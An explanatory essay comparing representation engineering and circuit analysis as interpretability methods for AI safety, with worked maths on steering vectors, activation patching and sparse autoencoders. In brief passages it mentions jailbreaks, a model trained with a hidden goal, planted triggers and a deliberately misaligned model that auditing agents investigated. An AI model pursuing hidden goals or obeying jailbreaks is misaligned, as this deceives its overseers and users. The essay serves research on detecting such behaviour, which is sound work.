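# Representation Engineering and Circuit Analysis: Which Has Done More for AI Safety?

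## How the two approaches work

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what happens inside a trained AI system. Developers design the training process, but that process sets billions of numerical weights that nobody chose individually and that, in most cases, nobody understands. A model can pass every test its developers give it for reasons that will not hold once it is in use. Interpretability matters for safety because examining the model's internal computation might expose such a problem when its answers do not.

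Representation engineering (RepE) works from the top down. A researcher names a concept, such as honesty, and searches a large language model for the pattern of internal activity that goes with it. Circuit analysis works from the bottom up. A researcher tries to work out what each part of the network does and how the parts combine. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes bottom-up work, which "identifies the roles of network components", from concept-led work, which "identifies network components for given roles". From 2023 to 2025, proponents of RepE argued that their approach had produced usable safety results and that circuit analysis had produced almost none. Both approaches operate on the same quantities inside the same models, so this section describes those quantities first.

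### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a score (a logit) for every token that might come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that process a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. A layer typically contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each neuron in the MLP takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. One common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

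Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the picture that researchers now use for how these parts fit together. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every component reads from the stream and adds its own output to it. With x for the stream, and following a 2026 review of that paper, one layer does this:

x₁ = x₀ + (sum of attention head outputs, computed from x₀)

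x₂ = x₁ + (MLP output, computed from x₁)

The next layer starts from x₂, and a final matrix turns the last vector into logits. Because components add to the stream instead of overwriting it, later layers can use what an early layer wrote. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of a mechanism in two language models, found that the models write features into small subspaces of the stream and that later layers read them.

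An activation, written h below, is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. If it contains d numbers, it is a point in a space of d dimensions, and one can ask whether moving in some particular direction through that space corresponds to anything a person would recognise. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that it does: models represent concepts as directions, the strength of a concept is the length along its direction, and concepts combine by addition. In symbols, close to those of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*,

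h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where each d is the direction for one concept and each a is the strength with which that concept is present. The familiar example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", gives roughly the vector for "queen".

RepE depends on this hypothesis. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, point out that if representations were highly nonlinear, changing one attribute might unpredictably change others. They separate a weak form of the hypothesis (some concepts are linear) from a strong form (all are) and find much better support for the weak form. The weak form is enough for reading or changing honesty in a model, provided honesty is one of the linear concepts.

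### Extracting a direction and reading it

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) set out the top-down approach under that name and divided it into reading representations and controlling them. Both begin with contrasting examples. To study honesty, they told a chat model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and recorded its activations on statements under each instruction. When the text is otherwise the same, any consistent difference between the two sets of activations should be related to honesty. For a concept such as truthfulness, they used a single template that asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in an answer and ends just before the model would state the amount. By default, they recorded the activation at the template's last token, because the model's next word depends on the concept.

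The simplest way to turn such recordings into a direction is difference-in-means. Given n₊ activations from examples with the concept and n₋ from examples without it,

w = (1/n₊) Σ h₊ − (1/n₋) Σ h₋

To read the concept in a new activation h, researchers take the dot product h · w by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. A higher score means that h lies further along the direction. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, uses the same formula and then rescales w to length 1, which changes the size of the scores but not their order.

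Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two examples with the concept give (3,0) and (3,2), and two without it give (1,0) and (1,2). The means are (3,1) and (1,1), so their difference is w = (2,0). The second number varies in the same way in both groups, so the subtraction cancels it. A new activation (1,2) scores 1×2 + 2×0 = 2. The midpoint of the two means, (2,1), scores 4, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would classify the concept as absent.

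A linear probe arrives at its direction by training. It converts the dot product into a probability, p = σ(h · w), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts w to minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

over labelled examples, with y = 1 where the concept is present and y = 0 where it is not. The loss is small when the probe gives a high probability to the correct label. Difference-in-means uses only the two averages, whereas a trained probe also reflects how the examples scatter around them, and training will exploit any regularity that helps to tell the groups apart. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this can mislead. A probe may succeed on information that is present in the activations but that the model never uses, so they would treat a probe's success as a hypothesis to test by intervention.

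The method that Zou and colleagues introduced, linear artificial tomography (LAT), can do most of its work without labels. It sorts the activations into pairs, takes the difference within each pair and scales it to length 1:

δ = (hᵢ − hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

The direction w is then the first principal component of the δ vectors, the direction along which they vary most. Reading works as before, by dot product. The stimulus sets are small, usually between 5 and 128 examples or pairs. The name alludes to brain scanning.

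LAT works when the concept is the largest source of difference within the pairs, as the four points above show. Pairing (3,0) with (1,0), and (1,2) with (3,2), gives scaled differences of (1,0) and (−1,0). These vary only horizontally, so LAT recovers the direction of the concept. Pairing (3,0) with (3,2), and (1,2) with (1,0), gives (0,−1) and (0,1), so LAT returns the vertical direction, which is unrelated to the concept. Zou and colleagues report that random pairing is often good enough, but that a small fraction of their runs did much worse than average, when the sampled examples happened to share a superficial feature that the first component picked up.

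The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so LAT still needs a few labels to determine which end of the direction means "more honest". When the pairs are already matched, as with the honest and dishonest instructions, LAT also flips the sign of every other difference. It does this because principal component analysis first subtracts the average of its inputs, which would remove what the differences have in common if they all pointed from dishonest to honest.

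### Steering

Once there is a direction, changing the model's behaviour takes one addition. At a chosen layer, while the model runs, one replaces each activation h with

h + αw

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. The weights stay as they were. In the example, adding 0.5w moves (1,2) to (2,2). The score rises from 2 to 4, the halfway mark, and the second number does not change. With α = 1 the activation lands on (3,2), which is where one of the examples with the concept started. The vector w is now a steering vector, and later layers compute with the altered stream as if earlier layers had written it.

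Zou and colleagues also use two variations. One pushes an activation further in whichever direction it already leans, by adding w if h · w is positive and subtracting it if negative. The other removes the concept by projection:

h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

For (1,2) this gives (0,2), whose score is zero. The drawback of a fixed vector is that it pushes every input the same way. Contrast vectors are instead computed for each input, by running it under two contrasting prompts and subtracting the activations. They worked considerably better but require extra runs of the model each time it answers. A third option, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), avoids these extra runs by training a small add-on to the weights beforehand, so that the model's ordinary activations come to match the steered ones.

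Steering also checks the results of reading. Zou and colleagues note that a direction may predict a concept without affecting it, and they rank evidence accordingly. Prediction on new data shows only correlation. If stimulating or suppressing activity along the direction changes behaviour, that activity has a causal effect. If removing it lowers performance, it is necessary, and if restoring it brings performance back, it is sufficient. Their experiments mostly provide the first two kinds of evidence, while circuit analysis routinely tests necessity and sufficiency.

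### Finding a circuit

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph, made up of features and the weights that connect them. To find one, a researcher picks a behaviour narrow enough to measure, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and treats the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, MLPs or smaller units. The researcher then looks for the nodes that matter to that behaviour, and the standard tool is activation patching.

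*PatchLens* (2026) describes a version of patching that uses two prompts and three runs of the model. In the first run, the researcher gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. In the second, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the model answers "Rome". The third run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token the researcher swaps in the activation saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the sentence mentions. If nothing changes, the information was somewhere else. The researcher repeats the swap across layers, tokens and components to map where the information is.

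Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why swapping activations between prompts can be more informative than setting them to zero. An activation holds many facts at once, such as that the sentence is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states a location. Zeroing disturbs all of them, while patching from a well-chosen second prompt changes one and holds the rest fixed. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the language, patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the landmark, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates the part that selects which attribute to recall. However, patching cannot detect anything the two prompts share. A comparison of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss any component that handles political leaders in general. The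 top-down procedure depends on a good contrast for the same reason.

The direction of the swap matters too. Copying activations from a clean run, where the model shows the behaviour, into a corrupted run, where it does not, reveals which of them suffice to restore the behaviour. Copying from corrupted to clean reveals which ones the behaviour needs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that depends on two others, A and B, when researchers patch one component at a time:

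| How C depends on A and B | Clean into corrupted finds | Corrupted into clean finds |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C only |

They also describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer converts the combination into a high logit for "Prize". Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour. Restoring the neuron alone repairs the behaviour, because the neuron's saved output reflects everything upstream. An experimenter who ran only the restoring test would conclude that the circuit was one neuron.

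After listing the nodes, the researcher proposes what each one does and how they connect. Path patching limits the effect of a swap to one chosen downstream component, which shows whether node A acts on node C directly or through node B. This stage has no set procedure. Sharkey and colleagues describe a loop of intuition, custom experiments and revision that published papers rarely show. Researchers then test the proposed circuit as a whole by corrupting everything outside it, over a wide range of prompts, and checking whether the behaviour survives. They ask whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour of the full model (faithfulness), whether it leaves out anything important (completeness) and whether it includes anything unnecessary (minimality). According to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest circuit.

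The method has known weaknesses. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that the choice of metric and corruption method could change how results were interpreted. Some models also contain backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. In one set of experiments, backup heads compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so knocking out an important head made it look much less important than it was. The method also takes a lot of computation on large models, because each swap requires its own run and there are many components to test. Faster methods use gradients to approximate the effects.

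### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

A circuit diagram explains very little if its nodes each have several unrelated meanings. Individual neurons were the obvious candidates for nodes, and some neurons in vision models do respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but many do not. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. Elhage and colleagues observe that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in language models.

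The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks do exploit this. Their toy model squeezes a list of feature strengths x into fewer numbers and then tries to recover it:

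h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, weighted by the importance of each feature. If the network has two dimensions for five features that are usually active, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is only rarely active, the network starts to store the other three as well, which causes some interference between features.

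A geometric example shows why it matters that features are rarely active together. Suppose five directions of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and one feature is active at strength 1. Its own direction reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the two far directions read −0.81. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, and a bias of −0.31 removes the false readings on the neighbours, so only the active feature remains. The bias also lowers the true reading to 0.69, but longer vectors can make up the difference. If two features 144 degrees apart are active instead, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias reduces to zero after the ReLU, while the absent feature between them still reads 0.31 after the bias. If such coincidences are rare, fitting five features into two dimensions is worth the occasional error.

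Superposition also has a consequence for steering. Suppose another concept has direction v. After steering along w, its reading is

v · (h + αw) = v · h + α(v · w)

and the last term is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. When they overlap, pushing on one concept moves the other. Bartoszcze and colleagues accordingly see superposition as both a support and a problem for RepE. It explains why working with whole patterns of activity makes more sense than working with single neurons, and it also gives reason to expect side effects, particularly when several interventions act at once.

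For circuit analysis the task became to recover the overlapping directions themselves. Principal component analysis cannot do it, because it never returns more directions than there are dimensions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can. An SAE is a second, small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a list of strengths a from an activation h, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

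a = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Da = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, and the columns of D are the dictionary directions d₁, d₂ and so on. Each entry in the dictionary, with its direction and its strength, is an SAE feature. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The decoder's sum has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, so an SAE relies on the assumption that the hypothesis is right and that only a few concepts are active at a time.

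The five directions on the circle show why the second term is needed. An activation that consists of one feature at strength 1 also equals the sum of that feature's two neighbours at strength 1.62 each, so either description reconstructs it perfectly. The penalty is 1 for the true description and 3.24 for the false one, so training favours the true one.

In real models, researchers do not know the true features and have to label the ones they find. They usually do this by looking at the text on which a feature is most active, and they increasingly use language models for the job. Sharkey and colleagues list the difficulties with SAEs. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The features an SAE finds depend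 on its training data, and a concept that a researcher cares about may have no feature of its own. SAEs also describe activations without explaining how the weights produce them. To explain that, researchers have to return to circuit analysis, using SAE features as the nodes instead of neurons or heads.

Superposition also complicates circuit analysis, because overlapping features acquire connections that serve no useful purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to understanding a model's circuits in general. They studied attribution graphs, which trace how features led to the output on one example, mainly to avoid interference weights.

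### Two views from neuroscience

Zou and colleagues relate the two approaches to an existing distinction in neuroscience between two ways of explaining cognition, which they take from a 2021 paper by Barack and Krakauer. On the Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, cognition results from node-to-node connections between neurons in circuits. On the Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, it results from movement through representational spaces, which are implemented by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Circuit analysis corresponds to the Sherringtonian view and RepE to the Hopfieldian view.

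Zou and colleagues do not deny that representations arise from interactions among neurons, but they argue that a higher level of description is more useful. Programs reduce to machine code, but few people would study them that way, and in their comparison RepE is no more applied circuit analysis than biology is applied chemistry. They also make the stronger claim that a purely circuit-based account cannot be right, citing the finding that networks often keep working after entire layers are removed. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss closely related evidence, the backup heads, and agree that it fits badly with the usual definition of a circuit. They think analysts can handle this by treating the backup and the original as alternatives, either of which is enough. The evidence counts against any account in which each part has one indispensable job, but it does not show that circuits with redundant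 parts cannot be analyzed.

The analogy fits the earlier circuit analysis of neurons and attention heads better than it fits work with SAEs. An SAE feature is a direction across many neurons, the kind of population-level object the Hopfieldian view favours. Wu and colleagues could therefore run the same tests on SAEs and difference-in-means. To detect a concept with an SAE, they take the dot product of h with the feature's encoder vector, add a bias and apply a nonlinear function. To steer, they add a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to h. Work on representations also borrows from circuit analysis. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes how Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to locate representations of truth in LLaMA-2 before studying them with probes, and Wu and colleagues cite the same two researchers for difference-in-means. Reviewers classify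 the approaches differently. Bereska and Gavves class RepE as a separate, concept-based approach, whereas Sharkey and colleagues treat concept-based and bottom-up work as two methods within mechanistic interpretability.

The two approaches still differ in how they find a direction and what they do with it. Researchers compute a difference-in-means direction for a concept they have already named, and they can stop once the direction reads or steers that concept well enough. An SAE feature has no label at first, and a circuit analyst treats it as one node in a graph and still has to trace its causes and effects.

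## The argument that representation engineering has the better record

When Zou and colleagues introduced RepE in 2023, they claimed that it could already meet many of the safety aims of mechanistic interpretability. They also made the theoretical claim that a purely circuit-based account could not be right. But in an appendix they wrote that the field should pursue both bottom-up and top-down work, and that researchers could connect the two levels.

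Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and the last author of that paper, had already aired harsher criticisms in a 2022 post he co-wrote for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. He gave transparency research the highest rating for importance and the lowest for tractability. One criticism was that trying to explain a complex system's behaviour by working up from its basic mechanisms has a poor track record in other sciences. For instance, knowing the mechanisms of anatomy is of limited use in predicting whether a new drug will work. He and his co-author added that they did not necessarily agree with every criticism they listed.

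In October 2024, Zou, the first author of the RepE paper, compared the two approaches by their results in a talk, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability* (Zou, 2024). He began with a saying from research on attacks against AI systems, that attacks on systems nobody uses don't matter much, and thought the same held for interpretability. He found bottom-up studies of small models and constrained settings interesting, but thought they had little effect on how anyone monitored or controlled current systems. He credited top-down methods with making models more honest and more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. He still thought combining the two approaches could be interesting.

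Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) made the full argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a May essay for the online publication AI Frontiers. They were answering Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had written a month earlier that working out how models think seemed "a task of overriding importance" and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They recommended scaling down mechanistic interpretability and assuming, for planning purposes, that it will not work out. In the newsletter version, they open by reporting that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability. On the AI Frontiers website, they write more narrowly that DeepMind researchers had deprioritised SAEs.

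In December 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and would work on more practical problems. Hendrycks commented that this outcome had been entirely foreseeable, and he linked to his earlier criticisms. His forecast was right about complete reverse-engineering but less accurate about a smaller goal. In 2022 he had written that transparency researchers had set themselves the target of finding behaviour that another person had planted in a model, and had missed it. By 2025 researchers had found a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model, using SAEs among other tools.

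### The premises

The argument has four steps:

1. Bottom-up work has returned almost nothing that anyone can use to make AI systems safer.
2. RepE has produced usable results. Researchers have used it to make models forget dangerous knowledge, behave more honestly, resist attacks and act on different values.
3. The difference comes from the level of analysis. AI models are complex systems, and researchers understand complex systems by studying their high-level properties, not by assembling an account from the smallest parts.
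4. Research effort should therefore move from bottom-up to top-down work.

Premises 1 and 2 describe the past, and only premise 3 gives a reason to expect the same results in the future. If bottom-up work has disappointed because researchers chose the wrong problems or measured progress badly, they could correct those mistakes without giving up circuit analysis.

Hendrycks and Hiscott give each disappointing bottom-up method its own paragraph and cite what critics found, but they cover the successes of RepE in one sentence, with no figures, no comparison with simpler methods and no later tests by other groups. That sentence begins with what "we" have done since the original paper, so Hendrycks is vouching for work in which he took part. Some of the missing figures have been published, such as the gain of 18.1 percentage points that Zou and colleagues reported on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of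 questions that invite common misconceptions. But a reader could not judge premise 2 from the essay alone.

Premise 1 has support from a less partisan source. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field against most of its critics but concedes that he cannot point to a success story in safety. His example is GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it through further training and a new system prompt, without tracing it to a circuit or to particular activations. However, the concession covers interpretability as a whole. Potts credits most gains in safety to behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design, which counts against premise 2 as much as it supports premise 1.

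### The five exhibits

Hendrycks and Hiscott support premise 1 with five cases, all of which they count as mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve that term for explanations that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable. Most of the five cases do not fit the still narrower definition of circuit analysis, which requires a set of components, the connections between them and an intervention to test both.

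Feature visualisation, which Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced in 2015, shows what activates a chosen neuron in an image classifier. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that neurons often respond to several unrelated things and that visualisations tend to look abstract and strange unless they are hand-picked. Both objections are fair, and the first led circuit analysts to SAEs. But the method describes neurons one at a time and does not trace the connections between them, so at most it labels the parts of a circuit.

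A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, usually an image, that mattered most to a model's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested these maps by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change when the weights are randomized. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM did not. Hendrycks and Hiscott present this as a failure of saliency maps in general.

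*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results of such tests depend on the data. Guided BackProp also passed when tested on purpose-built images. Whether or not a method passes, its saliency map relates the input to the output and does not identify internal components.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events, and those from a collection of novels suggested a third theme. Annotators who looked at ten top sentences at a time found a pattern for 80 per cent of neurons, but the patterns changed from one dataset to the next.

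This was not circuit analysis either, because nobody traced a connection or intervened on the model. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions across all the neurons and found patterns for 82 per cent of them, against 14 per cent for sentences drawn at random. They cautioned that using concept directions to reduce bias could have unintended effects unless researchers check the directions on several datasets. There is more reason to trust a RepE direction than a random one, since it comes from a deliberate contrast, but a direction that works on one dataset may still mean something else on another.

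The study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, is circuit analysis, and its results were mixed: months of work produced a partial explanation of how the model does one task. SAEs are a tool for finding the units of a circuit, and the complaint is that they were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. So of the five cases, one is clearly circuit analysis and another is a method used in it. In 2023, Zou and colleagues, including Hendrycks, listed saliency maps, feature visualisation and mechanistic interpretability as three separate approaches. The older cases show that researchers can be too quick to believe an appealing picture, but this is true of both traditions.

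### Weather, gases and brains

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that interpretability should start from high-level characteristics, because the interactions of many parts give a complex system properties that no part has alone. They note that meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere and that few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Zou gives the example of the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas and can be used to make predictions without any information about single molecules.

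The gas law works because gas molecules are interchangeable and their individual differences average out. Statistical mechanics, a theory of the parts, explains this and why the law fails under some conditions, such as high pressure. Zou grants that the law rests on this theory. Nobody has a comparable theory for language models. Training gives each component its own weights, and no theorem guarantees that a score for honesty captures everything that determines whether a model will deceive. Some high-level law may still hold, but researchers would have to establish its limits by testing it or by studying the model's components.

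The analogies also don't establish which level is the right one. Weather forecasters ignore molecules, but they calculate step by step how air and moisture move between regions of the atmosphere. Circuit analysis with SAE features also works above the lowest level, because its units are patterns across many neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines the field by its search for causal mechanisms, and a mechanism can have large parts. Even Zou describes the aim of top-down work as getting a sense of the "high level mechanism".

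One reader answered Hendrycks and Hiscott with an experiment on this point. In a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model, removing single features barely changed the predictions in 13 of 15 cases. When the reader grouped features that tended to be active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is one small study. It supports the essay's preference for larger units but undercuts its choice of method, because the larger units came from SAEs.

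Hendrycks's 2022 list makes a more precise objection, taken from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Dividing a system into parts works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, have no feedback loops or nonlinear interactions, and interact in ways that can be examined in pairs. Activation patching does not require the second condition, because the component stays inside the running model while the researcher changes it. Feedback is also limited, because information moves only forward through the layers within a single pass, although each generated token becomes input for the next pass. The other conditions cause trouble, as backup heads show, so circuit analysis is likely to be slow and its results incomplete. RepE has a similar difficulty with overlapping directions.

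Potts replies more generally that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. The fact that people built them supports this less than it seems to, because nobody chose the individual weights. A stronger reason is that a researcher can record every activation in a model, change any one of them and run the same experiment again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

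That access also weakens the comparison with human self-knowledge. Hendrycks and Hiscott observe that drivers often cannot say why they chose one parking space over another, and they doubt that anyone could explain an AI's reasoning in full. But the drivers are relying on introspection. An outside investigator who could record and alter their brain activity might still learn something about the choice.

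### Compression and edge cases

The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, a billion times less. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp could capture such a model's behaviour. If one could, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who similarly argued that if simple rules were enough to recognise pedestrians in images, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

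This argument is strong against a short explanation of everything a model does, but weak against a partial explanation that has to answer only one question. An accident investigator can establish that a cracked fuel line caused an engine fire without describing the rest of the aircraft. Likewise, a researcher who wants to know why a model refused a request, or whether it relied on a planted trigger, does not need an account that could replace the model. An explanation can also be long, like the documentation of a large program, if people can consult the part they need. Hendrycks anticipated this reply in 2022 and rightly warned that a group whose members each understand one part may not understand the whole, but many safety questions concern only a part.

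RepE depends on the same defence, because a direction is an extreme compression. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, one of the models Zou and colleagues used, an activation contains 5,120 numbers, and a direction reduces them to a single score. At two bytes per number, the direction takes up about 10 kilobytes, while the model's weights take up 26 gigabytes. Nobody objects that the honesty direction fails to explain how the model does arithmetic, and circuits should be judged by the same standard.

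The worry about edge cases is more serious. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers, and that compression discards these situations even though risks often arise in them. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining things encourages learners to look for general patterns and can make them overlook exceptions. An incomplete circuit could give false reassurance, as in the Chinchilla result, where a small change of format made the explanation less accurate.

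A single direction can miss edge cases for the same reason, since it applies one rule, drawn from a small set of examples, to every input. When Zou and colleagues added a harmfulness direction to make a model refuse dangerous requests, the share of harmless requests that it followed fell from 94 to 86 per cent. With a conditional version of the intervention, it fell to 88 per cent. Zou replies that directions from a small, constrained set of examples generalise well to new prompts, styles and settings. This evidence is relevant, but a direction can perform well on new prompts on average and still fail on rare ones. Edge cases are therefore a reason to test both directions and circuits on unusual inputs, but not a reason to prefer directions.

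### Models that lose layers

Hendrycks and Hiscott offer one empirical finding for premise 3, that models often behave largely the same after researchers remove entire layers. They call this a strong argument for RepE because it indicates that individual components reveal much less than their organisation does. Zou and colleagues had already cited similar findings, one from 2016 on image classifiers and one from 2023 on language models.

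Later work shows that the finding depends on what one measures. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and then retrained the models on answers from the intact originals. On tests where a model only has to choose among fixed answers, a Llama model kept about 90 per cent of its original performance. On tasks where it had to write out an answer, it kept 63 per cent. The damage was worst in mathematics and code. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with retraining on problems of the same kind:

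| Model | Intact | After removing layers | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

Removing a single layer sometimes sharply reduced performance. Shrestha and colleagues asked a Llama model simple questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer, so that rambling or repetition could not explain a failure. Accuracy fell substantially when they removed certain layers near the middle. In a Qwen model, removing layer 23 caused many more unmatched parentheses in code. Removing other layers made little difference, and summaries held up well in most cases. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reported findings consistent with these results across tasks and model families, with shallow layers mattering most for retrieval and middle and deep layers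 being essential for reasoning and generation.

Removing particular layers broke particular abilities, which is what one would expect if some components have specialised jobs. If every layer did a little of everything, removing one should weaken all abilities slightly. This result takes away most of the support that layer removal gave to premise 3, though it does not prove that anyone can find the circuits responsible, and a layer is a very coarse unit. When models do survive the loss of a layer, backup components may be the reason, and circuits can include those.

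### Other causes of a poor record

Premise 3 is one explanation of why bottom-up work has produced so little for safety, and it has to be weighed against others. Hendrycks himself gave another in the 2022 list, where he argued that machine learning advances through metrics and that transparency research had none. DeepMind's researchers later said something similar about their work on SAEs. They had judged progress by how accurately and sparsely SAEs reconstructed activations, and they learned much more once they tested whether SAEs helped with a specific task.

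Another possible cause is the choice of problem. A RepE researcher starts with a concept such as honesty or harmfulness, so a method that works has an obvious use in safety. Circuit analysts have often chosen behaviours that are easy to isolate, such as recalling which city a landmark is in. Even a perfect explanation of that behaviour would not make any model safer. Potts therefore urges the field to analyse phenomena that people care about. Bottom-up researchers could follow that advice and adopt better tests while continuing to study circuits.

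## What counts as a usable safety result

Whether RepE has produced usable safety results, and circuit analysis almost none, depends on what "usable" means. It could mean that a method worked once in a paper, or that it runs every day in a product with millions of users. Four levels are worth separating:

| Level | What it takes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The method works on an example that the researchers chose | They may have chosen the example because it worked |
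| Tested gain | The method beats simpler or cheaper ones on data that played no part in building it | The test may not resemble the real problem |
| Safety decision | People responsible for a model rely on the method, for instance in an audit before release | They might have reached the same decision without it |
| Routine use | The method runs regularly in a deployed product | A cheaper method might do the job as well |

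Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), a tool for describing activations in words, have reached every level except routine use. In an NLA, one language model turns an activation into a text description, another turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) edited a description that suggested Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit", making it refer to a mouse instead. The result counts as a demonstration because steering with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

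To test whether NLAs help, researchers asked AI agents to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents with an NLA beat the baselines in most set-ups, while SAEs did not reliably help. Two of the researchers tuned the grading rubric against their own judgements and then froze it, but they also added a clause that gave credit for evidence from model internals. The change was reasonable, but it favoured the kind of tool they were testing, so a rerun by another group would be valuable.

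Anthropic also used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

A method does not have to pass through the levels in order. A company can use a tool in an audit before anyone has compared it with a cheaper one, and a tool can outperform others on a benchmark without affecting any decision. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues count only decisions that people would not have made without the insight. By that standard, the discovery of the faulty data is better evidence than a statement in a safety report that the auditors also looked at activations.

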